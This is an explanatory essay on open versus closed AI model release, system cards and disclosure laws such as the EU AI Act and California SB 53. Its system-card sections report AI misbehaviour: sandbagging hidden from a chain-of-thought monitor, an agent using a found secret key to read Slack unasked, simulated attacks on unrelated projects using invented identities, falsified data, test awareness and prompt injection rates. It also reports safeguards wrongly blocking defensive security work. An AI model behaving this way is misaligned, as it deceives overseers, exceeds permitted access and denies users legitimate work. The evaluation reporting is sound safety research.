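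Amodei made this objection in a July 2025 podcast interview, transcribed on The Singju Post. With open source, he said, people can see the source code, but "Here we can't see inside the model". He added that a major benefit of open-source software, letting many people build on one another's work, doesn't carry over to AI in quite the same way, and he called open source a "red herring". The interviewer had asked whether cheap open models might take Anthropic's customers, so Amodei was talking mainly about competition. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, quotes Nvidia's reply that thousands of startups and developers were improving safety and that lobbying against open source would make AI less secure. Nvidia didn't address whether anyone can see inside a model.

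Tan and colleagues, who want more openness, also reject the comparison with open source software. They write that the "source" in open source used to mean the complete blueprint, while open weights provide "only the finished artifact". They argue that without the training data and the post-training methods, outsiders can't verify a developer's safety claims and can only observe the model's outputs. The claim about outputs goes too far because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, people with the weights can also obtain the activations, which are the signals passing through the network, and the gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the result. But neither records what the developer did during training.

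Published source code doesn't guarantee inspection either. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used free program for encrypting internet traffic, was in public code for about two years before researchers disclosed it in 2014. Open-source software became trustworthy through decades of maintenance, and people would have to do comparable work on models, mostly by experiment. Some researchers have begun to study how contributors could propose small changes to a model's weights for a maintainer to check and merge, much as they do with code.

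The flaws in the comparison with software weaken the letter more than the academic paper. Kapoor and colleagues claim only that outsiders can investigate a model more deeply when they have its weights, which is true even if no one can read the weights like code. The signatories suggest that openness will make AI secure as it did software, and they would need evidence about AI to support that.

### When "open" means only the weights

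Another objection is that companies call a model open while withholding most of what an inspector would want. According to *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a proposal from a group at the Linux Foundation, companies falsely promote models as "open-source" when they have published only the weights, a practice critics call "openwashing". The reports on many of these models give limited information about the training data and post-training, and outsiders often can't reproduce the test results. The licences can also mislead, because an open-source licence covers the code that defines a model's architecture but not the weights.

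Journalists don't use the term "open source" consistently either. Cybernews reserves it for models released with their weights, source code and full training data. CBS News requires only public source code, so it says Kimi can be both open-weight and open source. Tse and colleagues concede that most models people call open source are really open-weight, and that no one can fully reproduce a model's training from its weights. Yet they credit Z.AI with China's "first open-source trillion-parameter model" without saying whether the company published the training data.

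The label "open source" affects what customers think other people have been able to check. A manager may assume that some expert has looked through the model's training data, but no outside expert could have done so if the developer released only the weights.

Builders of fully open models answer this charge by publishing the rest. Basdevant and colleagues describe several early examples. In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, along with tools to reconstruct exactly how it had fed them the training data. Researchers could use these to study how a model changes as it learns. Later that year the LLM360 project published its data, settings and checkpoints, arguing that partial releases force other teams to rediscover details the first team already knew. The Allen Institute for AI followed in 2024 with its first OLMo models and more than 500 checkpoints. Apertus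 1.5 is a recent example.

*The Model Openness Framework* provides a way to check claims that a model is open. It lists 15 components of a model release and sorts releases into three classes, from the minimum needed to use a model to a complete set under open licences. Each release must include an inventory of its components and their licences, so a buyer can see what is missing before relying on the claim.

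Few of the most powerful models would reach the top class. Tan and colleagues write that private companies train most of them and largely fail to give details of the training data or the evaluation procedures. A fully open developer takes on the legal risk of sharing data as well as the cost of training. Tan and colleagues want governments to fund public data, training and hosting so that open projects can compete. The signatories of the July letter also ask for public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, but they don't offer to publish the data behind their own models.

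## The case that closed developers can be transparent enough about safety

Supporters of closed release argue that developers can tell people what they need to know about a model's safety without publishing its weights. A firm choosing a model wants to know how often it fails and in what circumstances, and a regulator wants to know whether it could help someone build a weapon. Nobody can answer these questions from the weights without running tests, and the developer has already run many tests whose results it can publish. On this view, open release is only one way to let outsiders check a model, and it is dangerous for the most capable models because nobody can reverse it.

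### Other ways to get the benefits of open release

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, many of whom worked at the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI, made an early version of this case. The paper accepts that open release had until then brought large net benefits for most software and AI. It focuses on models that might soon cause extreme harm, for example by helping non-experts obtain biological weapons. It recommends keeping some of these models closed, at least at first, and pursuing the benefits of openness by other means.

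One of those benefits is that outsiders find problems the developer missed. Seger and colleagues think open release matters more for finding unexpected abilities than for finding simple bugs, such as a fault that exposes users' data, since a developer can collect bug reports from the public and fix the bugs cheaply. People sometimes discover unexpected abilities months after release, by combining a model with other software or training it further, so testers may need to alter the model as well as prompt it.

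The authors suggest several ways to let outsiders test a model without releasing it to everyone:

- Staged release. The developer offers a small version through a service, watches how people use and misuse it, and only then offers a larger one. Rivals may take its customers in the meantime, unless regulation makes everyone wait.
- Outside audits before release. The Alignment Research Center, for example, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities before the public could use it.
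- Gated download. Vetted researchers receive the weights and training code to run on their own hardware, with some risk of a leak.
- A research API. Vetted testers can retrain the model more freely than customers can, but the weights stay with the developer.
- Safety bounties. The developer pays members of the public who report new safety failures.

OpenAI offered $20,000 of API credit as prizes in a bounty for ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions. The company said the submissions revealed little that its own testers hadn't already found. Perhaps its testers were thorough, or perhaps people can't find much through a chat window. Seger and colleagues say it is unclear how much such limited access hinders testers.

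They also argue that a closed service makes repairs more likely to last. Updates to ordinary software usually improve it, so users want them. A safety update to a model often removes an ability, which gives users who liked it a reason to keep the old version. For instance, someone who makes nude art with an image generator won't want a version that refuses to draw it.

Dario Amodei set out a current version of the position in a post that Anthropic published in July 2026. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks dangerous ones may carry more risk than closed models, because they are hard to safeguard or monitor and impossible to recall, but he wants tests to determine how much more. The mandatory tests he proposes would check whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological attacks, and whether they are poorly aligned,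 meaning that they behave in ways their developers and users didn't intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He says testing would have to be global to work, so China's government would have to agree to it.

If Amodei is right, testing is what matters, and a thoroughly tested closed model is better understood than an untested open one. But he doesn't say in the post who should see the results. A government could require every test he wants while customers learned only that the model had passed.

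### What a customer learns from a system card

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more than some other closed developers, so their documents are a favourable test of the argument. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it published a seven-point *Safety overview* (2026) and a system card containing the tests behind those points. Astra compares favourably with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most of the points, but the fifth is that Astra is harder to monitor.

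OpenAI's card for Astra reports a weakness in the company's ability to monitor the model, which a company interested only in flattering its product would have left out. Like many recent models, Astra writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI uses software to check this text for signs that the model is doing something it shouldn't, but Astra's chain of thought reveals less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI instructed both models to answer questions wrongly on purpose and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, the company probably couldn't catch it reliably.

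The card also has information downstream developers can use. OpenAI tested Astra on tasks in email, sales and other workplace software, with ambiguous instructions that made mistakes likely. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user before acting.

| Unwanted outcome | Astra without the policy | Astra with the policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy |
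|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 3.4% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% | 7.4% |
| Data leaks | 4.3% | 4.5% | 8.8% |

The policy reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions but did not reduce data leaks, so a firm that lets Astra handle customer records needs another way to protect them. The firm can also learn from the card that OpenAI's new monitoring system for misbehaviour doesn't cover its Chat Completions API and can't automatically pause some conversations on another API.

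The card is less useful for predicting how often Astra will fail in ordinary work. OpenAI chose difficult cases for most of these tests and warns that the rates don't represent normal use. For example, it measured factual errors on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. So customers can tell that Astra makes fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on hard cases, but not how many it will make in their own work.

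One test came closer to normal use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and used monitoring software to look for serious misbehaviour. The software flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one flagged case, Astra had been asked to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. It found the service's secret access key and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, without asking. The software detected misbehaviour from the chain of thought, which OpenAI says is less revealing in Astra, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the software missed.

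Different tests of the same weakness can also give very different results. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that the model will follow them. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests models against attackers, gave attackers 15 tries at each scenario and estimated that they would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios. If each try had the 0.21% success rate from OpenAI's test and the tries were independent, attackers would succeed at least once in about 3% of scenarios. The number of tries explains only part of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from differences between the attacks. A firm whose software reads thousands of emails from strangers should plan around the 8.5% figure.

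Anthropic's cards also include some unflattering comparisons. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Its assessment of Claude Opus 5 a month later relies partly on its earlier rating of the more capable Claude Fable 5 as very low risk, and Anthropic reports that Opus 5 shows no new worrying traits. That is a reasonable way to save effort, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

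### Testers from outside the company

A reader doesn't have to rely entirely on the company's own tests, because the Astra card includes results from outside groups. These are some of them:

| Tester | What it measured | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, a security company | Real software and hardware challenges solved by finding and exploiting flaws | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
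| SecureBio, a non-profit | Harmful biology requests refused | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| SecureBio | Harmless biology requests answered | 95.3% | 99% |
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Runs with falsified data in a simulated research task | 17 of 10,000 | 36 of 100 |
| AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK government | Samples in which the model controlled its chain of thought as instructed | 93% | 48% |

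Some of these results are bad for OpenAI. A laboratory using Astra for legitimate biology would see more refusals than before, and a model that can control its chain of thought may be able to hide things in it.

AISI's other tests produced the most disturbing result. The institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises that it had already failed several times, and left internet access on, apparently by accident. In some runs Astra attacked open-source projects unrelated to the exercise, writing malicious code for them and inventing identities to deceive their developers. No real projects or developers were affected, because other models simulated every response. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Anyone giving Astra a similar task can use this result by stating explicitly what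 is off limits.

OpenAI published this result in the card but left it out of the seven-point overview, which a busy customer is more likely to read. The overview's third point is that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In the card, the same point ends with a sentence about the limits of the evidence, but the overview omits that sentence too.

The outside testers also describe the limits of their tests. Apollo had three days, and could read the chain of thought on only two of them. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's responses mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. AISI had a similar problem, because Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the exercise was a simulation.

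A government institute such as AISI has less reason than a private tester to please the company, because it doesn't need the company's next contract. But it still depends on the company for time and access. AISI couldn't finish testing how well people can monitor Astra during long tasks. During its cyber tests, OpenAI's service sometimes failed to return up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning, which AISI had planned to use for monitoring.

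In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. An evaluator who works there all year has more than three days to study a model, and can watch it during training rather than first seeing it shortly before release. That could matter a great deal for accidents inside the laboratory, since a system card published with the finished product comes too late to warn anyone about them. A software developer who blogs as antirez argued, in reply to Amodei, that the first serious AI accident will probably happen within a leading company while its staff test a new model.

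But an evaluator who spends months among the company's staff may become reluctant to embarrass them. A lot will depend on who picks the evaluators, whether the company can dismiss them, and whether they can publish findings without its permission. If the company controls all of this, the public may not hear about the additional problems that embedded evaluators find.

### Reasons for withholding information

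OpenAI says it left several details out of the Astra card for security reasons. During testing, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, and OpenAI did not name the products because some systems might not have a fix yet. It also withheld three detailed scenarios of biological and chemical attacks, which it showed only to selected outside experts.

This reason is convincing for software flaws only until the makers release a fix and users have had time to install it. After that, OpenAI could publish the names. The argument continues to hold for weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released. But it doesn't apply to most of what an ordinary customer wants to know, such as error rates.

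Keeping weights secret can also hurt defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation, because the safeguards on advanced closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Closed developers address this by giving vetted users special access. With OpenAI's version of this access, Astra completed 92% of requests to prove that a software flaw is exploitable, compared with 2.4% without it. A defender who hasn't joined before an attack will have to apply during it or use an open model.

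Developers also withhold information to protect trade secrets. Seger and colleagues note that some large developers restrict access partly because of competition. Competition justifies keeping the weights private, since a rival that had them could sell the same model without paying to train it, and it justifies keeping many training methods private too. It is a weak reason to leave out the details of a test. OpenAI published results on how well Astra writes code for the company's own hardware, which would surely interest a rival more than those details would.

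Keeping weights secret also protects closed developers less than it seems to. In his July post, Amodei says that Chinese developers can get within a few months of the leading American models by distilling them, which requires only the models' outputs. He concludes that governments should deter large-scale distillation. But if he is right, closed developers are already losing much of their advantage, while their customers go without information that the developers could share with little loss.

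Companies have less reason to disclose their legal risks. A list of training sources would help authors and publishers sue, and the Astra card's section on training covers the data in one sentence. OpenAI says there that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, in part to reduce personal information, but doesn't explain why it discloses no more. If the reason is the risk of lawsuits, the secrecy protects the company and harms people with possible claims against it.

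Legal exposure is a much weaker reason to stay silent about known flaws, since a published warning can shift some of the liability to customers who ignore it. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has reason to publish its models' limitations even while it hides its training data. The Astra card is roughly what such a company would be expected to publish.

### Who chooses the tests, the testers and the words

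The main objection to relying on closed developers is that they choose the tests and write the reports themselves, and small choices in scoring can change the result. OpenAI set a warning line at 80%, the level of agreement among experts, on a set of 60 questions about making biological weapons. Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong and 90% if they counted as right. OpenAI reported both scores and relied on the higher one, which is the cautious choice. A less careful company could have published only the lower score, and readers would have had no way to know about the higher one.

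OpenAI also replaced two of its three tests for help with designing new biological threats. It set the warning thresholds for the new tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra reached none of them. Readers can see the scores and thresholds, but they can't tell whether different tests would have given a worse result. In defence of the change, OpenAI published the old results one last time and explained a flaw in one of the old tests. Some versions of the model had worked out how many options were correct from a label the test's designers had left in the software.

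Supporters can also point out that the company's own tests are sometimes harsher than those run by outsiders. Irregular, an outside tester, saw no successful attacks on fully protected targets. When OpenAI's staff let Astra work on a browser without expert help, it broke into a version that lacked some protections in 29 hours and into the official release 12 hours later. The company put Astra at the Critical level of its own safety framework, which meant stricter safeguards. This is good evidence that in-house testing can produce bad news. But a model's ability to break into a browser also shows buyers that it is powerful, while a high error rate in customer service doesn't make it more appealing. A company that is honest about hacking may therefore be less honest about other risks.

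Seger and colleagues warned in 2023 that a company left to itself could choose an "easy" or "friendly" outside auditor and give favoured auditors the best access. This doesn't always happen, since AISI's and Apollo's sections of the Astra card contain findings unfavourable to OpenAI. It is harder to judge the four private organisations that tried to break Astra's safeguards. OpenAI doesn't name them, and reports that none found a method that met its criteria for a serious failure.

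Changes in wording are harder to check than changes in numbers. Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds at which the company must take extra precautions, including one for help with new biological and chemical weapons. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the company redefined this threshold so that a model would cross it only if it could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". Previously, significant help to an attacker would have been enough. Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the system card. The blogger thinks "revision" is accurate, and on his description that seems fair, since the new threshold is harder to reach. Anthropic's defenders could reply that he caught the discrepancy because the company had published both documents.

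Companies can also change or remove what they have disclosed. Anthropic first wrote in its card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, when it had also trained on the public test puzzles. It corrected the statement in November 2025, replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on puzzles that it hadn't trained on, and recorded both changes in a log. In February 2026 it added the word "frontier" to a commitment about future models in the card for Claude Opus 4.6, so the commitment covered fewer of them. Anthropic explained that this matched the wording of the original commitment.

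OpenAI keeps a log too. On 22 September it recorded that it had corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the original test wrongly. Two weeks earlier it had removed a chart from the section on how Astra reasons about being graded or monitored, saying that the chart caused confusion. Readers of the card can still learn that the chart existed, but they can't see it there.

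These logs are a safeguard against unannounced changes, and the corrections show that staff keep checking a card after publication. But a log contains only what the company chooses to record, and outsiders would have struggled to find the mistake about the puzzles. An open-weight developer can also rewrite its documents, but outsiders can still check them against saved copies of the weights. If a closed developer edits its report and retires the model, they lose that check.

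Seger and colleagues want auditors to publish their reports or send them to a government overseer, and they want regulation to make developers respond to the findings, rather than asking the public to trust companies to resist these temptations. They suggest that governments consider making audits mandatory for large and potentially dangerous models, and Amodei wants testing to be mandatory. Both defenses of closed release therefore assume that somebody other than the developer will be able to insist on the tests.

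## The case that disclosure must be required by law, whatever the release

Outsiders learn about an open model only if somebody examines it, and they learn only what the developer chooses to report about a closed one. People who want disclosure required by law think neither is good enough. They argue that developers will reliably tell others what they need to know only when they have to, even if they publish the weights.

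The argument is that disclosure can harm the developer while benefiting other people. A developer that reports a high error rate in Spanish may lose customers, while the report benefits Spanish speakers it has never dealt with. A developer that lists its training sources makes it easier for their authors to sue. Putting the model's weights online doesn't reduce either risk.

The record of voluntary disclosure gives this view some support. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found model cards for only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face. Anyone can upload a model there, so many of the others are probably little-used experiments. But established companies can become less transparent too. AI21 Labs, which publishes the weights of its flagship model, disclosed its training compute, energy use and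 carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, according to Wan and Klyman. They also found that companies are most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release, and they don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these topics.

### Three audiences under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. As a rough guide, they cover models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that many operations, so the rules cover models far smaller than the largest ones. They apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

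The core duties, in the text of the European Commission's *Article 53*, depend on who receives the information:

| Recipient | What the developer must supply | How | Open models that qualify for the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Office, and national authorities through it | Technical documentation, including architecture, training process, data, computing power, energy use and evaluation results | On request, in confidence | Exempt |
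| Downstream developers | Intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, technical specifications, integration instructions, and the type, origin and curation of the data | Without being asked | Exempt |
| The public | A summary of the training content, on the AI Office's template | Published with the model | Still required |

Evaluation results are on the AI Office's list but not on the Commission's list for downstream developers. Suppose the firm with Spanish-speaking customers asks a model's developer for the error rate in each language. The firm can argue that Article 53 entitles it to "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, which it can't have without that figure. The developer can answer that the figure is a trade secret, which the same article protects. The guidelines leave such disputes to case-by-case assessment, so the firm can't be sure of getting the figure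 even from a developer that complies in good faith.

The public summary must follow a template that the AI Office published in July 2025. It is meant for authors and publishers, and for people whose personal data a developer may have used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template describes three sections, covering general information, a list of data sources, and how the developer processed the data. The list separates public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from the web, users' own data and synthetic data, and developers can give less detail about some of these to protect trade secrets. The European Commission's *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* quotes the Act's standard that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A novelist can therefore learn what kinds of sources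 went into a model, but probably not whether her novel was among them.

Every developer must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rightsholders have opted out of data mining.

Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and the Commission can add others. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold, and may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

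### Where the exemption for open models ends

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence needn't prepare the file for the AI Office or the one for downstream developers. If it is based outside the EU, it needn't appoint a representative there either. To qualify, it must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model.

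The Commission's guidelines add that the developer can't make money from the model. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that a developer loses the exemption if it also sells the model under a commercial licence or asks for users' data in exchange for access. It may sell optional services if people can use the model fully without them. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, the licence may include only a few restrictions, which must be reasonable, safety-oriented terms against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

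Suppose a university trains a language model with 10²⁴ operations and releases the weights, a description of the architecture and instructions under the Apache 2.0 licence. It must publish a training summary and have a copyright policy, but it doesn't have to tell anyone what its tests found. If it had used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it would lose this exemption and have the same obligations as a commercial developer, unless it persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk.

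Someone who alters an existing model rarely takes on these duties. The Commission treats them as the developer of a new model only if the alteration used more than a third of the original's training compute, and even then they have to document only what they changed. A firm that trained an open model further on its own Spanish cases would use far less compute than that.

All of this is how the Commission interprets the Act, and it enforces the Act accordingly. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

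### The first requests for information

For a year the AI Office oversaw companies' duties but could not penalize violations. It helped companies comply and treated signatories of the code of practice as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and in serious cases can restrict a model's availability in the EU.

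The office used the first of these powers within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of letters. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Mondaq dates the letters to 29 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and he may be closer to the facts because he represents model developers in their dealings with regulators. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives "more than thirty" as the total number of companies that received letters of either kind.

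The Commission hasn't named the companies, and in October it was still reviewing their replies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that a request doesn't establish a breach. Some companies may not have been required to publish anything yet, because the Act gives models released before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. But if Mondaq's account is right, the office suspects that many developers ignored a duty they could have met by filling in a short form, and it began to press them only once it could fine them.

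A downstream developer that believes a model's developer has broken the rules can also start an inquiry by lodging a complaint with the Commission, and employees can report anonymously. The AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An author who can't find a model's training summary therefore has no formal complaints channel of her own, though the law requires the summary partly for authors' benefit. A firm that builds on an exempt open model can lodge a complaint, but it can't get documentation that way because the developer doesn't owe it any.

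### State laws in the US and a promise in Washington

American states have passed narrower laws. None of the three below has an exemption for open models:

| Law | Who is covered | What the public can read | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians, free or paid | A high-level summary of the training datasets | Nothing |
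| California SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A report on each new model and, from the larger companies, a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from models used internally |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most powerful models | Safety frameworks | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

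California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its definition of deploying a model includes letting others use, modify or copy it, so a company that publishes weights must produce the same report as one that sells access. The report must cover the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Companies above the law's revenue threshold must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

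SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A customer reading an SB 53 report can learn whether the developer checked if the model helps with biological weapons, but will find the model's error rate in Spanish only if the company volunteers it. Governments have good reason to start with the worst harms, but most customers' decisions depend on ordinary ones.

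SB 53 also does not require anyone to check the reports. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted in the California report that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that combined published safety protocols with annual third-party audits. An audit rule would come closer to the "trust but verify" policy they recommend.

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*, the accord is voluntary and its commitments include internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These commitments concern how a company governs itself, so a company could honour all of them without telling its customers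 anything new, even if the auditor found out a great deal. A signatory could also leave the accord without breaking any law.

### Is the EU's exemption justified?

Disclosure duties in American law depend on a model's size and its developer's revenue, while those in the EU also depend on the model's licence. The reason given in the preamble to the EU's AI Act (*Recital 104*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) is that a model with an open licence and published weights, architecture and usage information is already transparent. The Commission adds that open models support research and innovation.

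A better argument for the exemption is that the duties fit open developers badly. A company that sells access knows its customers and can send them a file. A volunteer project doesn't know who has downloaded its model, earns nothing from it, and may have no lawyer to decide which facts the file must contain. If projects had to supply documentation in order to publish, some would stop publishing, and outsiders would lose the weights as well as the documentation. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, warn against burdening small companies while larger ones carry on as before. The exemption also excludes models with systemic risk, which answers part of the worry about safety, because the most powerful open models must still meet the duties.

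But a developer can qualify for the exemption without publishing the information that the exemption lets it withhold. It has to publish the weights, architecture and instructions, none of which shows what the tests found or where the model fails. According to the recital, open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data, which is why developers must still publish a summary of it. The same reasoning applies to test results.

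The ban on making money from the model also restricts companies less than it seems to. On WilmerHale's account, a well-funded company can apparently give away the weights, sell optional hosting or support, and still qualify. Such a company could easily afford to write the file.

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues say that the threshold for a disclosure duty should follow from the policy's goal. Here the goal is for downstream developers to understand a model's limitations, and a free licence is poor evidence that they do. An exemption that followed this goal would excuse small projects from preparing the AI Office's file, which few officials would ask them for, but would still require a page stating which tests the developer ran, what they showed and which limitations it knows about. A developer that had not tested for something could say so.

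Defenders of the present rule could object that even a one-page disclosure creates legal risk for a volunteer who makes a mistake, and that the AI Office can't police thousands of small projects. The second objection seems right, but it applies equally to the training summary, which these projects must already publish. The first published summaries are some evidence of whether small developers can cope with the requirement.

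### The first training summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues, two researchers at Trinity College Dublin and one at Mozilla, searched for summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty took effect. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They then searched an index of open-source models and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss Apertus project, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. They also scored a document that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model, which looked like the template but didn't claim to be a summary under the Act.

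The researchers broke the template into 242 checks to grade the documents. Checks on whether a field is complete, clear, consistent or correct counted toward a transparency score, and checks on whether a reader can find and understand the information counted toward a usefulness score. One researcher marked each check as met, partly met or not met, and a second reviewed the marks. They gave more weight to checks they thought more important, such as specific details of data sources, and left out any that didn't apply.

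| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Most of the faults in the four real summaries were easy to fix. SpeakLeash lost marks for sending readers to separate papers for details of its public datasets, and Hugging Face lost marks for leaving out a field on synthetic data. Microsoft's document had more serious problems. Where the template asks whether the developer trained on publicly available data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". However, Microsoft released Phi-4 before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to publish a summary.

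The study is good evidence that a small team can fill in the form well, which weakens the claim that disclosure rules are too burdensome for open projects. It can't settle whether open developers comply more often than closed ones, because the researchers found most of their sample through an index of open-source models. This doesn't affect their finding about the six large companies, whose summaries they searched for directly. News reports at the time supported that finding, and Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required.

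The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, so a good grade doesn't mean the public learned much. Bria AI got an A for usefulness although it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires little detail. The researchers also graded the documents without seeing the training data, so a developer that left out an embarrassing source could still score well. The summaries are scattered, too. The Act requires developers to publish them alongside the model, and in practice developers put them on Hugging Face pages, company websites or Google Drive. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the AI Office collect the summaries through an online form and host them in one place, which would also make missing ones obvious.

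### Three ways a disclosure law can fail

Even a complete, honest and easy-to-find summary might not help the people it is for. Shen and colleagues identify three mistakes that lawmakers make about training-data disclosure, which they call the specification gap, the enforcement gap and the impact gap.

The specification gap is the distance between the goal of a law and the facts it makes companies disclose. Shen and colleagues work backwards from what someone wants to know to the least disclosure that would answer them. These are four of their examples:

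| Question | Least disclosure that would answer it | Difficulty in checking the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on my book, or on my personal data? | A search of the training data that returns yes or no | Only someone with the data can confirm the result |
| Does the data represent the people the model will serve? | A large random sample, or all the data | An outsider must establish that the developer really used it |
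| Were benchmark questions in the training data? | An account of how the developer processed the data | Nobody outside can verify the whole process, though the model's answers may betray large omissions |
| Did the people who labelled the data get fair pay? | Details of who they were and what they earned | Consumers can't check, and regulators depend on complaints |

No current law requires the search tool in the first row. The EU template and AB 2013 require only descriptions of the data, so even when a law is meant to protect authors, an author can't learn from the disclosure whether she has a claim.

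Lawmakers could fix this by choosing the goal first and then asking for the information that serves it, which sometimes won't concern training data. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can correct for biased data during training, so representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model. A list of the Spanish websites in a training set, for example, wouldn't reveal the model's error rate in Spanish.

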